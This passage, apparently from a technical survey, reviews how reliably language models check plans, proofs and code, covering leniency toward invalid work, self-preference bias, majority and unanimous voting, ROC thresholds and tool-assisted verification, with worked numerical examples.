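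The training mistakes were artificial, since each was an action taken from later in the same plan. Spotting an action that comes too early may be much easier than spotting the mistakes the model makes when planning. Even a model that detected mistakes perfectly would still have to choose the next action, and on a long problem that is harder than detecting mistakes.

Kambhampati and colleagues also conclude that if models cannot judge their own plans, they cannot improve by training on the plans they write and approve. The results with Gemini weaken this argument, because the plans the model approved would include a larger share of valid ones than an unfiltered set. But Bohnet and colleagues did not train a model on such plans, and training on any false positives among them would reinforce the model's mistakes.

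Training on reliable verdicts does improve checking. Kokel and colleagues trained Granite 8B, a small open model, on questions from eight domains whose answers came from planning software. Its accuracy on yes-or-no validation questions rose from 46% to 80% in five other domains, which shows that some of the skill carries over. This fits the view that models need corrections in their training data. The training improved planning less consistently. On a separate test of writing plans, the model's score rose from 24 to 44 in Blocksworld but only from 14 to 15 in Logistics.

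In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out the preconditions and effects of every action as they plan. The training data included faulty plans with explanations of what was wrong. With this method, called PDDL-Instruct, up to 94% of the models' plans on standard benchmarks were valid. That figure measures planning and is little evidence of how well the models check their own plans, because an outside checker, VAL, checked each step during training. Verma and colleagues chose an outside checker, citing evidence that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning well enough.

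## Why accepting too much is common, and whether it is worse for a model's own work

Language models often recognise valid work reliably but also accept much that is invalid. Researchers have several explanations for this leniency. Some apply no matter who wrote the plan, while others apply only when a model judges its own work.

### One missed fault is enough

Suppose a verifier checks a plan step by step. If the plan has a single fault, the verifier accepts it whenever it misses that fault, which happens with probability m. A valid plan of n steps has no fault to miss, but the verifier could invent one at any step. If it does so with probability h at each step, independently, it rejects the plan with probability

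1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

With m = 20%, h = 1% and n = 12, the verifier misses the fault in 20% of bad plans and rejects 11% of good ones. The false-positive rate is m(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹, or 18% rather than 20%, because a verifier that misses the real fault may still reject the plan for a nonexistent fault elsewhere.

This verifier is lenient on a 12-step plan, but not on a long one:

| Steps in the plan | False-positive rate (m = 20%, h = 1%) | False-negative rate (h = 1%) | False-negative rate (h = 0.1%) |
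|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 18% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 16% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 12% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 7% | 63% | 9.5% |

Once plans reach about 19 steps, the verifier rejects a larger share of good plans than it accepts of bad ones. For it to stay lenient on 50-step plans, h, the chance of inventing a fault at a sound step, would have to be below about 0.4%, less than a fiftieth of the chance of missing a real fault. The structure of checking therefore explains high recall only if invented faults are much rarer than missed ones.

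Models may accept too many faulty plans because they can miss a fault by writing nothing about it, but have to make a specific false claim to invent one. Still, GPT-4 often made such claims in graph colouring, where it described edges that did not exist.

The calculation also assumes that the bad plan has only one fault. If each bad plan had two faults and the verifier missed each independently, it would accept only about 4% of them. A random sequence of actions usually goes wrong in several places, which may be why GPT-4 accepted none of the 100 random Blocksworld plans but 30 of the 100 that Stechly and colleagues had constructed to contain an impossible action. However, the misses may not be independent, because a model that has lost track of one block can overlook every fault involving it.

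Nobody seems to have published both false positive and false negative rates by plan length for a language model checking classical plans. The prediction that models shift from accepting too much to rejecting too much as plans get longer is therefore untested on classical plans, where it would be easiest to test.

### Fluent and familiar text

Jain and colleagues call the leniency of their 14 judges "agreeableness bias", a name that describes the result but doesn't explain it. Models may accept text because it reads well, or because it resembles what they would have written or what they saw in training.

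Some evidence links acceptance to wording. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained to earn high scores from a verifier that grades individual steps of reasoning. When the experimenters rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the score it had gained in training disappeared. Rephrasing should not make a sound argument unsound, so the verifier must have been rewarding the answers' wording as well as their logic.

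Lu and colleagues tested familiarity more directly by calculating the probability each verifier assigned to each solver's text. They subtracted each solver's average across all verifiers, because some text, such as the short, conventional answers of the Llama 3 models, is easy for any model to predict. Verifiers still accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose text they assigned unusually high probability. This is a correlation across pairs of models, though, and models that write alike probably also make similar mistakes, which could explain the result.

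Familiarity may also explain a result from linguistics. *BLiMP* is a test of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be grammatical and the other ungrammatical. According to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), 5.5% of *BLiMP*'s pairs are faulty, but a panel of three language models flagged only 1.7%. Even if every flag had been right, the panel would have found less than a third of the faulty pairs. Six of the seven validators in the study were worse than a single human judge at finding them. The models may have learned the same textbook grammar as the people who wrote the test, or seen the test itself in training. Either could lead them to accept the intended answer even if they had no general tendency to agree.

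Fluency is a weak explanation for errors on formal plans. A Blocksworld plan is only a list of actions, and invalid plans read just like valid ones. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 saw the plan without the reasoning behind it, so no persuasive argument could have swayed it. A general tendency to agree also cannot explain why GPT-4 rejected almost every valid plan when the same domain was described in unfamiliar words.

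### Harder problems and stronger generators

How often a verifier errs also depends on what it is judging. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions testing reasoning in ordinary language, drawn from 12 benchmarks. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o each answered every problem 64 times. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate. Each model then judged answers from all 15, reasoning step by step before giving its verdict.

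Recall was higher on easier problems in all three subjects and across model families, so verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder problems. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

On the structural account, recall should fall somewhat on hard problems because they tend to need longer solutions, but Zhou and colleagues found a more specific cause. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one submitted. On hard problems their own answer was often wrong, which led them to reject correct ones. This mistake appeared in 39.1% of the false negatives in the hard group.

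Comparing answers in this way would work badly for plans, since most planning problems have many valid solutions. A plan verifier also needs it less, because it can test each action against the rules without solving the problem itself.

The generator's strength, unlike problem difficulty, affected error detection much more than recall. For example, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the stronger generators' errors did not simply come from a harder set of problems.

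They attribute the rise to the type of mistake. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate language model labelled the errors and found fewer surface errors the stronger the generator was. A plan could go wrong in the same way if the generator gets one block's position wrong and then bases every later action on that mistake.

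On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose almost in line with the verifier's own problem-solving ability. But on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, with valid and invalid answers given equal weight, and on hard problems in ordinary language the verdicts were worse than chance.

Filtering helped weaker generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because the smaller model made mistakes that GPT-4o could recognise.

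Given these results, we should expect a strong model to be lenient with its own answers even if it doesn't favour them for being its own, because they come from a strong generator.

### How models judge their own answers

Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. They tested 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, none of which is a planning benchmark. Three consist of generated puzzles and calculations (logical formulas, Sudoku and matrix multiplication), two cover school and competition mathematics, and four cover knowledge and common sense.

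Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems had higher false-positive rates on their own answers and those of related models, but slightly lower rates on answers from other families. They still judged more accurately overall, partly because they rejected fewer correct answers.

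Similarity seemed to matter even between different models. Lu and colleagues measured how alike two models' solutions were by comparing lists of numbers that represent the solutions' content. The more alike the solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the verifier accepted. This held among 24 pairs of models from the same family and among 108 pairs from different families. Across families, greater similarity also went with a smaller verifier gain, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear relationship.

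Training for reasoning raised the solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average and that of the older Qwen2.5 models by 8.2%. In both families, it also raised the false-positive rate when models checked their own answers and reduced the gain from self-verification, but it increased the gain from verifying other families' answers.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards solutions like their own, but some of the pattern would arise without this bias. The errors a strong model sees from other families come, on average, from weaker models, so they are easier to catch than its own. A highly accurate model also has less to gain from filtering its own answers, because few of them are wrong.

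### Errors that survive the first check

Lu and colleagues also suggest a different explanation for why strong reasoning models gain so little from judging their own answers. These models may already check their work while solving a problem, which would leave little for a second check to find. To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

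To see how large this effect could be, suppose a model writes 100 wrong drafts. Sixty contain a kind of error that the model catches 80% of the time, and the other 40 contain a kind it catches only 10% of the time.

| | Easily seen errors | Rarely seen errors | False-positive rate when the model judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking while solving | 60 | 40 | 48% |
| The model checks and repairs its drafts first | 12 | 36 | 73% |

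The model is equally good at checking in both rows and is not biased toward its own work. Its false-positive rate rises because the first check has removed most of the errors it can detect. A different model, with different weaknesses, could still catch many of the remaining 36.

This account fits the effects of reasoning training well, but the evidence for it is thin. The keyword search covered only four model families, which differ in many ways besides how often they check their work. The keywords are also a crude measure of checking, since "wait" could occur in a problem about a bus queue, and even a genuine check may find nothing. A better test would be to prevent a single model from checking its work while it solves the problems, then measure whether its false-positive rate on its own answers falls.

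The account also overlaps with the shared blind spots explanation, since it assumes that each model has errors it rarely sees. Unlike Lu and colleagues' main explanation, it does not require favouritism.

A model that judges an answer by solving the problem again could be especially bad at catching its own mistakes. Suppose it solves hard problems correctly 30% of the time, and half of its failed attempts repeat its earlier mistake. It would accept 30% of correct answers and 35% of its own wrong ones, so an answer it accepted would be less likely to be correct than one it rejected. If it solved 80% of the problems, it would accept 80% of correct answers and 10% of its own wrong ones.

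### The same error with a different author

Showing a model the same error twice, once as its own and once as somebody else's, makes it easier to test whether authorship itself matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. The error appeared either in the user's message, which the model answered, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model continued. The errors ranged from claiming that 1 + 1 = 3 to faulty steps in long solutions.

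Tsui found that models reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when an error was in their own reply than when the same error was in the user's message. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message would recover from about 28% of them in its own reply. Because the errors were identical, lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

However, the test measured whether a model would interrupt its own answer to correct it, not whether it could judge a finished plan on request. The errors also came from outside the model, so they may have been easier to recognise than those it makes naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if they came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helped with at most about one in nine of these natural errors. The models may have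 lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. Most of the ordinary training sets in the study contained almost no examples of an answer with a mistake followed by a correction. In two of the three sets written by reasoning models, a typical example contained dozens of words such as "wait". When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets, the difference shrank by 76%. Reasoning models showed little difference, and a reasoning version of Llama 70B did slightly better on errors in its own reply in two of three tests.

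This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that reasoning training raises the false-positive rate on a model's own answers. But both could be true if training teaches a model to correct the errors it can detect as it writes, because most of the errors left in the finished answer would then be ones it can't detect.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then checked the patches with the project's tests. When models rated patches in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen correct patch would have outscored an incorrect one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's own previous message, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The drop came mostly from leniency, since ratings rose mainly for incorrect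 patches.

Both figures stayed at 99% when another model had written the patch, even if the conversation presented it as the judge's own. In a related test of code safety, explicitly telling a model who had written the code hardly changed its rating. The bias therefore seems to occur only when the model wrote the patch and the conversation also presents it as the model's own work. The planning experiments described so far mostly used separate prompts for planning and checking. This should avoid much of the bias, but not the errors a model would miss in any conversation.

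### Favouritism or a repeated mistake?

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much models favour their own work when they judge it in a fresh prompt. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether answers met requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. For each judge, they divided its false-positive rate on its own failed answers by its rate on failed answers from unrelated models.

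| Judge | Ratio on instructions | Ratio on software tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A ratio of 1 means that the judge was equally lenient with its own failures and other models' failures. On the instructions, most of the ratios were too close to 1 to rule out chance. On the software tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to accept a failure if the code was its own. It may still have rejected most of its own failures. It gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so it must have accepted very few failures from other models. A judge that accepted 2% of other models' failures and 40% of its own would have the same ratio.

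GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot than those of weaker programmers. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by how often the 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which leaves little evidence of favouritism in that group.

Sorting by difficulty cannot show whether a judge favours its own code or repeats its own misunderstanding. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may well misread it again when predicting whether the program will pass. Pombal and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own output tended to favour it more, and that the familiarity of the text mattered less. This correlation suggests favouritism but does not prove it.

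Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. They gave a judge its own answer to a question and a better one, and recorded how strongly it preferred its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the preference came from the judge favouring its own work, it should disappear. Across 37,448 comparisons, about nine-tenths of the preference remained on average, which suggests that the judges were mostly just poor at judging questions they had got wrong.

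The remaining tenth varied between models. On a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 19 percentage points more than another model's, while Llama 3.2 3B favoured its own 13 points less. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the excess rose steadily from 3 points for the smallest model tested to 19 for the largest. The study used older models than Pombal and colleagues did, so the two sets of results may be consistent if favouritism grows with ability.

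Asking the judges to reason before choosing did not reliably help, and it seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models. One possible explanation is that reasoning led a judge to repeat its original mistake. These judges were choosing between two answers, and Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in such comparisons than when models judged each answer separately.

Overall, the evidence suggests that models accept more errors in their own work, mainly because they miss the same things when checking it as they did when producing it. Evidence from planning is scarce. GPT-4 accepted its own impossible actions only slightly more often than constructed ones, and chance or how the plans were selected could explain the difference.

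### What a second model adds

If a model has trouble detecting its own errors, a different model should catch some of them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in fresh sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of those 85 errors. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of their findings on average, compared with 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session.

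GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since it found 64 errors on its own in the same comparison, as many as Claude found in two reviews. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the other reviewers, did no better than Claude.

The study has other weaknesses. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The program compared keywords with error descriptions in Korean, but in the run used for the main comparison, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so Claude may have received too little credit. The errors were also planted, so the study did not test whether Claude misses the mistakes it makes naturally.

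A second model also makes mistakes of its own. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other models to gaps in those models' knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. In a plan verifier, such a false alarm would cause a false negative. The risk should be smaller in classical planning, where the prompt lists every available action, than in tasks that depend on current software or websites.

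Different models also share many errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among the larger and more accurate models. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar result for judges, in which the verdicts of nine leading models together carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

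### Where the pattern changes

Accepting too much is common among language models but not universal. GPT-5.5 and AceMath-7B-RM, both discussed earlier, were much stricter than most.

Whether a checker accepts too much or rejects too much also depends on how it checks. *Checking the Checkers* compares two checkers on the same competition problems. The language model accepted a third of wrong answers, while a rule-based program accepted none but rejected 10.4% of correct answers. Unit tests are also programs, but they tend to accept too much. The original tests for one set of programming problems passed 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection suggested that only about half of those samples were actually wrong.

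Reviewing its own work was not a consistent disadvantage for Claude in Song's study. Claude had the best score of any model on code and the worst on tutorials. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that were right.

A model can be lenient with its own work in one subject and strict in another. When Pombal and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick on code, it was 34% more likely to pass a failure of its own than one from an unrelated model. On medical advice, where the majority verdict of five models was used as the correct answer, it was 29% less likely.

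## Trading one error for the other, and reducing both

Making a lenient verifier stricter leads it to accept fewer invalid plans (false positives) but also to reject more valid ones (false negatives). To reduce both errors, a verifier has to get better at telling valid plans from invalid ones. Reported improvements often combine greater strictness with a better ability to tell plans apart, and one pair of error rates is not always enough to separate the two.

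### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Suppose a verifier scores each plan from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. The user then chooses a threshold, the lowest score that counts as an acceptance. An invented verifier that has scored 400 valid and 600 invalid plans could give these results:

| Accepted scores | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
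|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 240 | 18 | 60% | 3% | 93% |
| 4 or more | 340 | 72 | 85% | 12% | 83% |
| 3 or more | 380 | 180 | 95% | 30% | 68% |
| 2 or more | 396 | 360 | 99% | 60% | 52% |
| 1 or more | 400 | 600 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

Each row is an operating point, and the third has the same rates as the example verifier from earlier. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate and joining the points gives a ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). It runs from the bottom left corner, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them.

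Each increase in the threshold loses more valid plans per false positive removed than the one before. Raising it from 2 to 3 removes 180 false positives and loses 16 valid plans, while raising it from 4 to 5 removes only 54 false positives and loses 100 valid plans.

A better verifier has a higher curve, with more recall at the same false-positive rate. The curve is usually summarized by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen valid plan scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. The area is 93% here, compared with 50% for guessing.

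A yes-or-no verdict gives only one point, because there is no score whose threshold the user could change. The user could reject some accepted plans at random, but this reduces recall and the false-positive rate by the same factor, so precision stays at 68%.

With only one point per verifier, it can be hard to tell strictness from ability. On the university-level proofs described earlier, GPT-5.5 was much stricter than Claude Opus 4.8 and looks like the better judge, with a discrimination of 52 points to Claude's 34. But a standard statistical model suggests that they may be about equally able. It assumes that the scores of valid and invalid work follow two bell curves of equal width, and it measures ability by the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

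distance = z(t) − z(f),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The distance is 1.4 for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 for Claude, so strictness alone could explain the difference between them. For GPT-5.2, which did worse than GPT-5.5 on both rates, it is 0.8. The bell curves are only an assumption, but they show that discrimination can change a lot without any change in ability.

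### Moving the threshold

A verifier's score can come from the probability that a language model assigns to the answer "yes", or from a model trained to score answers, called a reward model. The right threshold for accepting an answer depends on the generator as well as the verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared how 19 reward models scored wrong mathematics answers from two versions of Llama 3.1. For 16 of the 19, a fixed threshold let through more wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version than from the 8-billion one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the larger version's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, which is no more than expected by chance.

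This qualifies the earlier finding that stronger generators' errors are harder to catch. These reward models gave the stronger generator's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong, and a new threshold corrected for that. Unit tests have no threshold to reset. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

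If the model gives no score, the user can change the prompt instead. A prompt that asks for faults may simply make the model more likely to reject any plan, which lowers false positives but raises false negatives. It can also give the model a better way of finding faults, as the step-by-step instructions of Bohnet and colleagues did. An experimenter has to measure both error rates to tell which has happened, because false positives can fall in either case.

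### Three independent votes

Another option is to ask for several verdicts on the same plan. Suppose the example verifier, with recall t = 95% and false-positive rate f = 30%, judges each plan three times and its verdicts are independent. The probability that a majority of the verdicts accept a valid plan is t³ + 3t²(1 − t), and the probability that all three accept it is t³. The same formulas apply to invalid plans, with f in place of t.

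| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Discrimination | Precision at a 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 68% |
| At least two of three accept | 99% | 22% | 78 points | 75% |
| All three accept | 86% | 3% | 83 points | 95% |

The majority rule reduces both errors. Requiring unanimity removes nine-tenths of the false positives but nearly triples the false negatives, from 5% to 14%. The number of accepting votes is a score from 0 to 3, and the two rules are different thresholds on it. Three independent votes therefore produce a higher ROC curve than a single vote does.

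Majority voting increases false positives, however, if the verifier accepts more than half of the invalid plans. With three independent votes, a false-positive rate of 60% would rise to 65% under majority voting but fall to 22% under unanimity. With an even number of votes, the result also depends on how ties are counted. Bohnet and colleagues counted a tie as a rejection, so with two votes, both had to accept.

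### Votes that repeat the same mistake

A model asked to check the same answer again tends to make the same mistake. Iyengar represents this by giving each candidate answer its own probability q of being accepted. Votes on a candidate are independent given its q, but q varies between candidates. If q is always 0 or 1, every vote on a candidate matches the first, so extra votes don't change the result.

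In a milder case, suppose that 90% of valid plans always pass and the other 10% pass half the time. Of the invalid plans, 20% always pass, 20% pass half the time and 60% never pass. A single vote still has 95% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, but three votes now achieve much less:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 95% | 30% | 68% |
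| At least two of three accept | 95% | 30% | 68% |
| All three accept | 91% | 22.5% | 73% |

Majority voting has no effect, and unanimity raises precision by 5 points instead of 27. Even with unlimited votes, unanimity could not raise precision above 75%, because a fifth of the invalid plans pass every time.

Majority voting can lower precision. Iyengar proves that this happens exactly when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance rate of correct answers, because precision depends on the verifier only through t/f. In one example, 60% of wrong answers pass a single vote 75% of the time, and the other 40% pass 5% of the time. Of the correct answers, 90% always pass and the rest never do. If 40% of all answers are correct, precision is 56% with one vote and falls towards 50% as the number of votes grows.

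Iyengar then examined published verdicts from eight language models, picking one at random for each vote. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. With the extra votes, the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

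Voting did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of problems solved by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The gains were larger when there were more candidate answers to choose from. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates put the largest gain at 10.0 points, about twice the actual figure, because it didn't account for how error rates varied with difficulty. The votes came from different models, and nine votes from a single model would probably agree with each other more often.

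### Voting in Blocksworld

Bohnet and colleagues tested repeated votes by one model in their repair loop, on 1,000 problems with 3 to 7 blocks:

| Votes per plan | Problems solved | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| 2, both must accept | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| 5, by majority | 84.6% | 14,000 |

Voting gained about 5 points, much less than independent votes would have. With one vote, the false-positive rate was about 9%, by the same rough estimate as before. A majority of five independent votes would have cut it to less than 1%, and the loop should then have come close to the 92.7% it reached with VAL on a similar set of problems. The loop fell 8 points short of that, presumably because the model accepted many of the same invalid plans every time.

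Two votes did as well as five, but judging by the number of calls, they seem to have worked differently. If every round used one call to plan and one for each vote, runs averaged about 3.2 rounds with one vote, 4.1 with two and 2.3 with five. Requiring two acceptances probably rejected more plans, both valid and invalid, while a majority of five may have accepted more of the valid plans when they were first proposed.

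On Mystery Blocksworld, one vote had already come close to VAL's result. Five votes raised the share of problems solved to 37.8%, a gain within the margin of error.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Different models reviewing the same work share many errors too, as the previous section described. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

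k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, which reduces nine judges to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even a unanimous vote would have got these 51 wrong.

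Language models often fail to catch another model's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on cases that a specialised judging model had got wrong with high confidence. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%), compared with 47.9% expected from how often they gave that answer in similar cases.

### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw

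Requiring a unanimous vote can reduce false positives even when the votes are not fully independent. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models check each proof several times and rejected it if any check found a flaw. On competition proofs, the results improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting made almost no difference.

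The paper's best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, with a prompt to look closely at one part and find errors. It stops at the first error it finds, and a proof needs at most seven checks. For GPT-5-mini on 1,000 proofs, the false-positive rate fell from about 34% to 18%, while recall fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. Discrimination rose from 58 points to 67.

Most of that rise could come from greater strictness alone. On the bell-curve model, the distance between valid and invalid proofs grew only from 1.8 to 1.9. The original operating point was lenient, and a stricter one nearer the middle of the same curve gives higher discrimination.

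The loss of recall may be smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked valid but GPT-5 had rejected under this method. Nine contained critical errors that the graders had missed, and nine had minor slips. GPT-5's objections to the other two were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model. In classical planning, VAL can check whether a plan is valid, so labelling errors would not explain a stricter verifier's lower recall.

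*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also accepts a proof only if all k runs accept it, and varies k to produce several operating points. It counts a detected error as the positive, so its recall rises with k.

### Training a better verifier

Training can move the operating point without improving the verifier. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues described earlier, adding difficult, mostly flawed proofs to the training data reduced both recall and the false-positive rate. On the bell-curve model, the distance between the curves was 1.0 before and after. The verifier became stricter but, judging by these figures, no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

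A cleaner test is to have the verifier score several candidate answers and pick the highest. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged, so a verifier can improve at this task only by ranking answers better. Trained verifiers improve at it. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained by reinforcement learning chose correct mathematics answers more often than majority voting did.

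In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier that reads a model's internal representations of all its candidate answers together. When choosing from 64 candidates, it improved accuracy by up to 6% relative to strong alternatives. Some of that advantage may not carry over to planning. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same answer, so agreement between candidates is good evidence of correctness, but two valid plans for the same problem may have few actions in common.

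### Giving the verifier tools

A program that checks even part of a plan can reduce false positives without lowering recall. Suppose a program rejects 60% of invalid plans and never rejects a valid one, and the example verifier judges whatever passes. If the two miss faults independently, the combined false-positive rate is 30% × 40% = 12%, recall remains 95%, and precision at a 40% base rate rises from 68% to 84%. Nothing improves if the program catches only faults that the model would have caught anyway, so the most useful tools catch the faults that the model misses. *T1* (2025) uses this arrangement for small language models, with a tool filtering out wrong solutions before the model judges the rest.

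Tools can also help a model write a checking program. Yin and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses, the software that lets a model call tools and run code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better programs in Anthropic's Claude Code than in a common harness. They accepted more valid solutions and rejected more invalid ones, and its discrimination rose from 54 to 66 points. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote stricter but worse programs in OpenAI's Codex. They rejected 92% of invalid solutions, up from 83%, but accepted only 34% of valid ones, down from 58%.

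In one shop task, Claude had to write a program to check an exchange of goods. In Claude Code, it carried out the exchange first and recorded the result, and its program accepted all nine valid solutions. In the common harness, it wrote the program without completing the exchange, and the program accepted none of the nine. Both programs rejected all eight invalid solutions. Claude also used more reasoning effort in Claude Code, so the tools may not fully explain its higher overall score.

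When a reliable check is expensive, as review by a person can be, a user can rely on the verifier's scores for clear cases and reserve that check for doubtful ones. With the invented verifier above, a user could accept plans that score 5, reject those that score 1 or 2, and send the rest to a perfect checker. This would accept 380 of the 400 valid plans and only 18 of the 600 invalid ones, a precision of 95%, and the checker would see only 302 of the 1,000 plans. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) treats this as a trade-off among the two error rates and the rate of calls to the stronger check.

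This approach depends on the weaker verifier being unsure when it is wrong. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) modelled voters that each err 20% of the time, except in the one case in ten where a shared failure raises their error rate. When shared failures raised the rate to 80%, unanimous verdicts were wrong 10% of the time. A strong check on the closest votes, about a quarter of the cases, left 7.9% of final verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% when the same number of cases was checked at random. When shared failures raised the rate to 90%, unanimous verdicts were wrong 24% of the time. Checking the closest votes then left 10.0% of final verdicts wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks, because too many of the errors were in cases where the voters agreed.

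### Translating a plan for a program to check

A language model can also translate the problem and the plan into a formal language and leave the verdict entirely to a sound program. Ramani and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the plan-verification task in PlanBench, a set of planning tests. GPT-4o or GPT-5 translated the English problem into a set of states and transitions, with one stage for each action, and the goal into a logical formula stating that certain facts eventually become true. NuSMV, a program called a model checker, then tested whether the formula held. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

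| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, formal check | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 40% |
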